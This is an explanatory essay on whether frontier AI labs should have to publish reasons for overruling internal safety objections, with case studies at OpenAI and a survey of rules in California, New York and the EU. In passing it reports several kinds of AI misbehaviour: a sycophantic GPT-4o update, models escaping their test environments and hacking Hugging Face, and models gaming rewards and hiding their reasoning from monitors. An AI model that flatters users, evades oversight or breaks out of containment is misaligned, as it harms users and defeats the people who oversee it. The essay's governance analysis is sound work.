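# Should AI labs have to publish reasons when they overrule internal safety objections?

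## What would the duty require, and who decides on releases now?

Frontier AI labs are companies that develop AI models at the leading edge of capability, the best-known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks, and argues that these systems both increase familiar risks and create new ones. Before a lab puts a new model into use, its safety staff test what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. They advise senior management, who make the decision. If management goes ahead against the advice, it seldom has to tell the public or explain why. A reason-giving duty would require the company to state its reasons.

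Suppose a lab plans to launch a model in ten days that finds security flaws in software far better than its predecessor did. The safety staff report that outside testers needed only an afternoon to get past the filter that blocks hacking requests. They recommend giving the model only to vetted security firms until engineers have rebuilt the filter, which would take about six weeks. The chief executive thinks the staff overrate the danger, since a rival already sells a comparable model, and releases it to everyone on the planned day with a promise to watch usage closely. The chief executive may well be right, but the people whose systems are now easier to attack may never learn that the staff wanted six more weeks, or why the chief executive disagreed.

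The staff's recommendation here is a *safety objection*, meaning a recommendation or warning from a company's own staff or safety body against a release, or against releasing on the proposed terms. Going ahead despite it is an *override*. Both concern a *deployment decision*, the decision to put a model into use, whether by the public or only by the company's own employees and internal systems.

Outsiders mostly follow such decisions through two kinds of document. A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which model capabilities count as dangerous and what safeguards each requires. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The recurring elements include conditions for halting development, timetables for testing, and some internal and external oversight of whether the company follows its policy.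 A *system card* is a document that a company publishes with a model, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Companies keep editing these cards after launch. In the weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI (2026) updated some of the card's behavioural tests and added an appendix on a new line of always-on agents that run on Astra. Not every developer publishes a card, and Ziosi and colleagues call adoption uneven.

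### Five settings

The proposal borrows from American administrative law, under which a court can send a decision back to a government agency that has not explained it rationally. Applied to AI labs, the duty could range from mild to severe, depending on what triggers it, what record it requires, when and to whom the lab must give its reasons, and what happens if those reasons are poor. A legislature, or a company that adopted the duty voluntarily, could set each of these separately.

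The duty's trigger determines which objections count. If any employee's written warning counted, almost every launch at a company with thousands of staff would probably trigger the duty. If only a formal finding by a designated safety body counted, management would have a motive to keep disagreements from reaching that body. A rule that covered only advice "not to release" would also miss the objection in the example, where staff asked for a smaller launch rather than a ban.

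The duty's trigger would also need a threshold for the size of the feared harm, and OpenAI itself uses two. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its main safety framework, covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European requirements, includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in its definition of severe harm. A duty that applied only above the higher threshold would probably not cover an objection about a cyberattack that shut a region's hospitals for a week.

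The company would have to record its reasons for overruling the objection. "We judged the remaining risk acceptable" is a reason, but it would fit nearly any launch. In a fuller record of the imagined release, the company would report that testers got past the filter, that staff proposed six weeks of restricted access, and that the chief executive refused because a rival's comparable model was already on sale. Readers could check the claim about the rival's model. Who writes the statement also matters, because it could misdescribe the objection. The objectors are the most likely to notice this, so a strict version of the duty might let them read the statement first or attach a reply.

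Publishing the reasons before release lets other people respond while the decision is still open, but it also alerts attackers to any weak filter and competitors to the launch date. Publishing after release avoids both problems, but by then the company knows how the launch went and can choose reasons that fit the outcome. One solution is to require the decision-maker to sign the reasons before launch and publish them some weeks later.

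A lab could give its reasons to the public, a regulator or its own board, and each could receive the same record in different detail. A regulator could read exactly how testers got past a safety filter, which no company should publish. A board, unlike the public, can dismiss the chief executive, but if only the board sees the statement, outsiders still won't know why the lab overruled the objection.

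The mildest version of the duty would rely on embarrassment alone for enforcement. A stronger one would let a regulator demand a better explanation, or fine a company that gave a false one or none. The strongest would copy the courts' *remand*, an order sending the decision back for the company to explain or make again, perhaps with the model off the market in the meantime. A remand could not undo the release of a model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it, because people could keep using the copies they had downloaded.

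### Who decides at OpenAI

Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework divides the work between an advisory group, the chief executive and the board. The framework tracks three areas of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level significantly increases existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the "Critical" level opens a new kind of threat, and needs safeguards during development as well. A release then goes through these steps:

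1. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper research first. Test scores inform this judgment without settling it.
3. For a model that needs safeguards, staff write a Safeguards Report: how severe harm could come about in this deployment, which safeguards block each route, how well they work, and what risk remains.
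4. The group recommends deployment, or asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes better ones or a different form of release.
5. The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board may reverse the decision or order a different course.

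The advisory group cannot block a release. OpenAI says leadership can decide without the group's participation, and that the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. A chief executive who dislikes the group's advice can therefore overrule it, decide without the group, or replace the members when their terms end. Only the board has authority over the chief executive. The framework lets the board as a whole reverse leadership's decisions, though OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

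Two features of this chain affect what should trigger the duty. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so the group will tend to object by recommending conditions on a release and will seldom oppose one outright. And if leadership decides without the group, there may be no formal objection to override, so a duty that applied only to formal advice would be weakest for the chief executive's most high-handed decisions.

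The documentation requirements are also uneven. The group has to give leadership its rationale, and OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary. Appendix B does not require leadership to answer the group in writing. The newer Frontier Governance Framework comes closer. In it, OpenAI commits to documenting why the remaining risk is acceptable, informed by the group's recommendations, and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might stop holding. Such a document could still be complete without mentioning that anyone had objected. What OpenAI promises to publish is a separate matter. The newer framework also adds another overseer for European purposes, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary.

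Appendix B dates from April 2025, and OpenAI has since been changing the rules around it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced that the company would "evolve" the framework. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and there were early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattack. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as already in progress.

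However, OpenAI kept using the old framework. *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, bases its Critical rating on that framework and links to the April 2025 version. Two days later, the company released the model with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections. At the end of September, OpenAI was still preparing a framework to codify its newer practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

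The same bodies were still in place in November, when OpenAI described three stages in a model's life: research, use by employees, and release to outsiders. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that a model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. A Japanese summary of the same document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that the Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage and that the Safety and Security Committee, now part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees them. The word "may" makes this weaker than Appendix B, which has the group review every deployment in scope, but the difference could come from the summary's wording.

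The middle stage, when employees use a model outside the research environment, usually gets too little attention. According to 日本時事新聞, the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, and OpenAI treats the step as a major change in risk. An override at this point would come before any public launch, and the public might have no system card to check for it.

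OpenAI already lets the advisory group settle one kind of safety dispute, though the group only advises on model releases. Any employee can propose that the company publish a safety incident, and if people disagree about publishing it, the group decides.

The staff who supply the group with evidence may also have been reorganised. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and told TNW that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the separate subjects. TNW makes a fair argument that this arrangement puts the risk analysts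 next to the engineers. But because a company can easily reorganise its teams, a duty to give reasons should not name a particular team in its trigger.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The other two companies separate advice from decision differently. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, and they could overrule the teams that wrote the risk reports. The officer was a staff member responsible for making sure the company carried out the policy. If the two decided to proceed, they had to share the decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they didn't need approval from either. The trust elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company. On a plain reading, the chief executive would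 have broken the policy by releasing a model over the officer's refusal, so the officer had a veto, which OpenAI's whole advisory group lacks.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gave the release decision to committees. It relied on *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Once a model reached one of the framework's critical capability levels, the company could make it generally available only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" had found the safety case adequate. The framework named several internal councils that might make that judgment. A council could therefore block a launch that a team wanted. It was much less clear who could overrule the council, though the lab is part of Google and answers to Google's management in the ordinary way.

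Both companies have since revised these policies, and who decides on releases may have changed. But the contrast still shows why the duty would be hard to draft. At OpenAI an override is easy to recognise, because the group recommends one thing and the chief executive does another. Where a council both weighs the evidence and approves the release, the objection may come from a minority of the council, or from an engineer two levels below it, and on paper the company has still followed its safety body's advice. A duty that applied only when an executive rejected the safety group's recommendation would cover few overrides at such a company, and would give OpenAI a reason to adopt the same structure.

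### The claims on each side

Supporters of the duty can argue that people decide more carefully when they know they must write down why, and that managers would abandon some overrides when they tried to justify them. Outsiders could also check published reasons against later events, which might disprove a chief executive's claim that close monitoring will catch misuse within hours. Safety staff would gain some leverage, but not a veto, because management would have to explain publicly why it overruled them.

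Opponents can reply that lawyers would write the explanation in wording that fits any launch, and that preparing it would delay releases, including ones that make people safer. They can also argue that staff who expect their warnings to be published will soften them or give them by phone, leaving the chief executive worse informed than before. A duty with real consequences also needs someone outside the company who can judge its reasons, on technical questions where the company holds most of the evidence. In the United States, the duty may also face a First Amendment challenge.

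## What happened when AI labs overruled their safety staff?

Both sides argue from a small number of known disputes, and many of the best-documented ones took place at OpenAI. Sometimes leadership rejects an advisory body's formal recommendation against a plan. In other cases, someone raises a concern by email or during testing, and leadership carries on. Leadership can also bypass a review by deciding before the reviewers have finished or by not asking them at all. A duty to publish reasons only for rejecting formal recommendations would be the simplest to write, since everyone could tell when it applied, but it would have missed most of these disputes.

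### GPT-4o's uneasy testers

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. On May 2, it published an unusually frank account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI had checked the new version in several ways before launch. Automated tests measured its skill at mathematics, coding and chat. Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered direct harm that a malicious user might do with it. Experienced staff talked to it in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people rate and use two versions of a product.

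The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no test in the release process measured it.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold the update back based only on the testers' impressions. It launched the update because the users who had tried the model had responded well. In its account, OpenAI wrote that "we" decided and named nobody. By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, the problem was clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. That Friday, OpenAI wrote that launching the update had been "the wrong call".

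An outsider might have spotted a flaw in the reason for launching. OpenAI had trained the updated model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings from users, which its A/B tests also count. A model that has learned to please users will probably do well in such a test. OpenAI now accepts that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that its A/B tests lacked the right signals. If the company had published "users preferred it" next to "some expert testers thought something was off", somebody might have asked what exactly users preferred about it. But leadership seems to have believed its reason, and would probably have signed it without hesitation.

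The testers may also seem more reliable in hindsight than they were. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. If they express unease about half of all updates, overruling them in April was more reasonable than it looks now.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It had released this update without an announcement, and it promised to publish known limitations with small updates in future. These are real changes, and the first gives testers' impressions more weight. But OpenAI could keep both promises without ever telling the public that its testers had objected to a launch.

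### Emails about monitoring

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, either to gauge how advanced the models were or to keep them secure. The New York Times, whose reporters saw the messages, published the story in September 2026, and Business Standard reprinted it as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the two employees, OpenAI added no security measures in response. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped their testing environments, broke into Hugging Face and attacked other organisations.

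Employees told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. This account comes from a Chinese summary of the story, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), and doesn't establish that Brockman or Stuckey answered the emails. A company spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for raising concerns. He also said OpenAI had slowed some of its research and needed to improve its safety work faster.

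The employees had complained about monitoring during tests, and there is some evidence that they had found a real weakness. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the company's admission that the software it uses to monitor models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Had the software run, it might still have missed the attack or caught it too late.

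Unlike in the GPT-4o case, the executives gave their reason in writing at the time, though only to the employees who had complained. They cited the release date, which didn't answer the employees' question about whether the monitoring was good enough. A release date can still be a respectable reason, since a delay loses the company money and makes users wait for a better product. But a company would find this exchange awkward to publish, and supporters of a duty to publish would expect that to make executives look at the monitoring before they replied.

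A duty that applied only to releases would not have covered the exchange, which was about how to test a model that OpenAI had not yet released. Other security complaints at the company had even less to do with a launch. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who say that staff raised concerns about security practices even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Former employees told the story's reporters that they weren't surprised when OpenAI disclosed in October that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. A complaint about office security is not an objection to a release, even though poor security could let a thief copy a dangerous model.

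### The advisers who opposed adult mode

The clearest formal objection came from outside the staff. In October 2025, OpenAI set up a panel of researchers to advise it on users' mental health. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the panel's role includes posing questions and helping define healthy interactions with AI. Hours after the panel was set up, Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. He had not warned his employees, and the council could comment only after he had made the decision public.

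OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says that the members voted unanimously against it. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get past the age checks. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said that OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it meant to go ahead despite these concerns.

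The council may not have taken a vote. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which draws on the same Journal report, describes eight members unanimously warning the company. The difference might matter legally, because a duty triggered by formal recommendations would probably cover a recorded vote, but a company could describe eight people voicing alarm at a briefing as a discussion.

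Altman had given his reasons in October. He wrote that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world", that it should treat adults like adults, and that it was confident it could keep minors out. Only the last reason is relevant to what the council said three months later, and OpenAI's internal figures cast doubt on it. According to The Decoder, the company's age-detection system at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so that error rate could have let in around 12 million of them. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) puts the error rate at about 10%, which would still mean about 10 million. This is the strongest example in any of the disputes of a published reason that someone could check, though outsiders could check it only because somebody leaked the error rate.

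Staff objected as well. The Decoder lists their worries as compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and users giving up real relationships. OpenAI also fired a senior safety executive who had opposed the feature. According to radio station KFGO's summary of the Journal's reporting, the company said it had dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The reporting doesn't establish whether her opposition played any part.

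The objectors got the result they wanted, at least for a time. OpenAI postponed adult mode in early March, saying it wanted to work on other products first and that internal concerns and technical problems had also played a part. It said the feature was still coming. Later that month it shelved the plan with no new date and said it would first study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats.

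Other pressures besides the council's advice helped stop the launch. The Next Web, relaying the Financial Times, reports that some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Models that engineers trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality. OpenAI had been ready to overrule eight advisers in January, but by March it faced the same advice along with unhappy investors and a product that didn't work properly. If the investors had been keen and the filters reliable, OpenAI might well have launched the product.

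### A review squeezed into a week

Of these disputes, Altman's October announcement comes closest to leadership skipping a safety review, though it isn't a pure case. The next closest example is GPT-4o's original launch in 2024, a year before the sycophantic update. A company representative acknowledged to the Washington Post that OpenAI had compressed the safety review into one week, and said this was "not the best way to do it". A spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners" on safety. Both statements appear in techyes' *Openai safety concerns agi*.

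The two statements can both be true. A week may be enough if the reviewers can run every test they consider necessary, and far too little if they have to drop some. But a rushed review, like a skipped one, may produce no definite objection for the lab to overrule. To cover such cases, the duty to publish reasons would also have to apply when a lab releases a model before the reviewers say they have finished.

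### When the objectors won

Safety staff and overseers sometimes get their way. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and its chief executive. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which Kolter recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed a model, and that nobody had pushed back.

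Kolter had some reason to present his own committee's performance well, but he was under oath and his claim is specific. The lack of pushback is also easy to believe, because a company has little to gain from fighting a "request" by a body that can order the same thing. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured terms that let the committee demand safeguards and halt a release. The wellbeing council could only advise, and OpenAI told it that the plan would go ahead anyway.

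The comparison suggests that formal power matters more than the quality of the argument, though a handful of incidents can't prove it. But the committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has any full-time staff. The committee can also only stop what it hears about, and the coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the failures that led up to the Hugging Face attack.

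The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A duty to explain overrides wouldn't change that, because nobody overrode the committee. Outsiders would read only about the arguments that safety staff lost, which would make the company look more reckless than it is. They also couldn't ask whether the delays had been worth it.

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported on September 28, 2026, that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar". The company had planned to launch the model in October, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Leadership may have made this decision without any objection from safety staff, but it still shows that a lab will sometimes give up a planned release and cite safety as the reason.

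### What a formal trigger would have caught

The four disputes that leadership won, at least at first, look like this from the point of view of someone drafting the duty:

| Dispute | Did a safety body formally recommend against it? | Did staff warn in writing? | Did the disputed release go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | No known recommendation | Not known | Yes, after a one-week review |
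| GPT-4o update, 2025 | No | Not known | Yes |
| Emails about monitoring | No | Yes | The dispute was about testing |
| Adult mode, 2026 | Yes, if an outside council counts | Not known | No |

A duty triggered only by formal recommendations would have covered at most one of the four cases, adult mode. To cover it, the law would have to treat outside advisers as a safety body and apply when leadership decides to go ahead with a plan. If the duty applied only once a product reached the public, it would have covered none of the four, because OpenAI never released adult mode and so would have owed no explanation for overruling the council.

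A duty triggered by any written warning would work better. It would cover the emails if it extended to testing. It would cover the GPT-4o update only if the testers had put their unease in writing and "felt slightly off" counted as a warning. If remarks that vague counted, almost every launch would trigger the duty.

An easier fix would be to require leadership to ask a fixed list of reviewers before each release, including the people who do the hands-on testing, whether they have any unresolved concerns. Any "yes" would count as a formal objection. OpenAI's promise to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch is a partial step towards this. GPT-4o's testers might have answered yes, and leadership would then have had to say why it was going ahead. The question would not have helped the two employees who wrote the emails unless the company also had to ask it before risky tests.

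A wider trigger has its own problem, because staff may doubt a whole class of models without objecting to any particular release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story, is based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. They pointed out that training by trial and error teaches models to game their rewards, sometimes by getting around safety measures, and that the most advanced models may hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people who know what a release could mean fear that executives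 will put profit first.

In response to the story, an OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The Anthropic spokesperson added that the company had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security.

Mills reports fears about what executives might do, but no decision to release a model against advice. The sources are also a tiny share of the two companies' staff, and worried people are probably more willing to talk to a journalist. But the story shows a gap in any duty to publish reasons that starts only at public release. One option under debate is to keep the most powerful models inside the companies and sell outsiders only products built on them. Such a model might never be released to the public, so its developer would never have to publish reasons,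 even though employees used it every day. Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### The overrides nobody hears about

Outsiders learned about most of these disputes because something went wrong or somebody talked. Users noticed that GPT-4o had changed. The Hugging Face attack made the emails newsworthy, and the Times described them about two months later. Somebody told the Journal about the council's meeting. Even Kolter's delays came out only because he testified in a lawsuit. If leadership overrules a warning, the launch goes well and nobody leaks, the public has no way of knowing there was a dispute.

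Relying on news coverage and leaks to learn about overrides can badly distort the picture. Suppose a lab overrules 40 safety objections in a year, and four of those releases cause visible trouble. Journalists investigate those four, and employees leak two of the others. The public now knows of six overrides, four of which went wrong, and might conclude that leadership is usually mistaken when it overrules its safety staff, even though it was right, or at least lucky, in 36 of the 40 cases. The public could also underestimate how often leadership is wrong, because some harms take years to appear or are never traced to a particular release.

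The known cases show that leadership has overruled or ignored objections that turned out to be well founded, and that its reasons were sometimes weak in ways an outside reader could have noticed. They can't establish that overruling safety staff is usually a bad decision.

OpenAI is probably so prominent in these disputes for a similar reason. The company has been through a trial, a major public incident and years of close press attention, so more of its internal arguments have become public. Its rivals may overrule their staff less often, or their staff may say less in public.

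Leaks also depend on employees' willingness to take risks. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, suggest in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that this willingness can change. If staff became more guarded, the public would hear of fewer overrides even if leadership overruled people just as often.

A duty to explain overrides only after accidents would preserve this bias, because the public would still see mostly failures. Requiring companies to report every override could help correct it by letting outsiders start to work out how often leadership was right. Outsiders would also need to know how often objectors prevailed, as Kolter's committee did. Companies could show this by publishing a yearly count of objections, including those leadership accepted, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

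## What must AI labs already explain about a release?

The largest AI companies must already publish a fair amount about each new model. California has required this since January 2026, New York will from January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. The companies have also promised more than the American laws require in some areas. But a company could follow all these rules and keep all these promises without telling the public that its safety staff had opposed a release. The European rules come closest to requiring that disclosure, but in a report to a regulator rather than to the public.

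### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risks, reviews its safeguards when deciding to release a model, and makes sure that staff carry out the policy. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework takes its 50-death, $1 billion threshold from the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Otherwise, the company chooses its own danger thresholds and decision-makers.

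A developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model. Large developers have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in it, along with the results and the role of outside evaluators. This duty covers the findings but not how the developer weighed them when deciding to release. In the imagined launch where testers beat a hacking filter in an afternoon and staff asked for six more weeks, the company would probably have to summarise the test but could leave out the staff's request.

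For models that only employees use, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment, normally every three months. The public has no right to see these summaries. This requirement is the only part of the law that regularly covers models a company never releases, and the summaries too cover risks but not disagreements about them.

SB 53 requires developers to give reasons in two cases. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that redacts part of a published document, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, must describe what kind of material it removed and why. Neither requirement makes a company explain why its chief executive rejected advice produced under its safety framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework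 gives leadership the final say, so rejecting such advice there doesn't break the company's own rules.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about following the framework, though it excuses a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable at the time. (Separate provisions protect some employees who report serious dangers.)

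*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the thinking behind the law. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies get some power to check their claims. According to the report, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be. That decision could determine whether a framework spells out what happens when leadership and safety staff disagree or just names the people in charge.

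The law may also get stricter. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had earlier opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after its models hacked Hugging Face.

### New York

New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and closely resembles California's law. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes its main provisions. The thresholds for computing power and revenue are the same as California's. Large developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework. All frontier developers must publish transparency reports and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. The public can't obtain New York's incident reports through the state's public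 records law.

The maximum penalty under New York's RAISE Act is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Registration opened on November 10. A week later the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reported, but the unit has had nothing to enforce yet.

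An earlier version of New York's law, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have come closer to requiring developers to justify releases. It barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. A company accused of breaking that ban would have had to argue that its decision was reasonable, and an overruled warning from its own staff would have weakened its case. The governor signed the bill on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments removed the ban.

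Illinois has passed a similar law, which starts in 2027 according to Chip Dispatch. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states together because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that supply general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. A company can show that it meets those duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory submits a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before putting a model on the European market.

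One part of the model report has the heading "Reasons for proceeding". In it the company must:

- justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used;
- give the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- describe how it decided to go ahead, including whether anyone outside the company informed the decision.

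This is much closer to a duty to give reasons than anything in the American laws. The second item is especially useful because it makes vague reasons harder to give. A chief executive who released the imagined hacking model because it would be closely monitored would have to state what would prove the monitoring inadequate. That might be a misuse campaign that ran for more than a day before anyone noticed, and the AI Office could then check whether one had occurred.

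The third item might bring an override to light, since it is hard to see how a company could honestly describe its decision without mentioning that its own safety group had recommended against release. But the Code doesn't specifically require companies to report staff objections. "Leadership decided after considering the advisory group's recommendation" would be true whether leadership had followed the recommendation or rejected it, and an official reading that sentence would have to know to ask which had happened.

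The public sees less because signatories publish only a summary of the model report, and only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can also remove sensitive material.

The fines are far larger than in America. Since August 2, 2026, the Act has allowed the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models they put on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The fines are for breaches of the Act, so a company can be fined even if it hasn't signed the Code.

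### What OpenAI promises

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises that for each major deployment it will publish the scope of its tests, the results for each category of dangerous capability, and "our reasoning for the deployment decision". It also promises to publish any other context about the model that was "decisive in the decision to deploy" and, for a model above the High threshold, information about safeguards. OpenAI may redact or summarise these disclosures to protect safety or its intellectual property.

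OpenAI's promise to publish its reasoning goes further than SB 53, but the company could easily keep that promise after an override without mentioning the override. The promise covers the company's reasoning, and an objection that leadership rejected was, almost by definition, not decisive in the decision to deploy. The advisory group's objection would be on file inside the company, and OpenAI has not promised to publish it alongside leadership's reasons.

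OpenAI has promised to explain publicly if it loosens its safeguards in response to a rival's release. It may do this when a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, but only in that area, and only if it has rigorously confirmed the release and judges that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are. The chief executive in the imagined launch, who pointed to a rival's comparable model, might have had to meet all these conditions at OpenAI.

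This is a small *comply or explain* rule, which lets a company depart from a standard if it publishes its reason. It suggests that OpenAI thought it could explain a commercially sensitive safety decision without revealing too much. Extending the rule to rejected advice would be a modest change in principle, but a company would probably find it much harder to admit that its own experts disagreed than that a competitor went first.

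OpenAI's (2026) newer Frontier Governance Framework, published on May 28, fits the European rules more closely. In it, OpenAI promises to document why the remaining risk is acceptable, in almost the same words as the European Code. OpenAI puts the results of its risk assessments in a model report, which also serves as the transparency report that California requires. It publishes details in system cards or elsewhere at launch, but doesn't promise to publish the whole justification.

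For models under the EU Act, OpenAI will do a new assessment and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something, such as a serious incident, has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk. It also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, which could happen often at a company with a fast release schedule.

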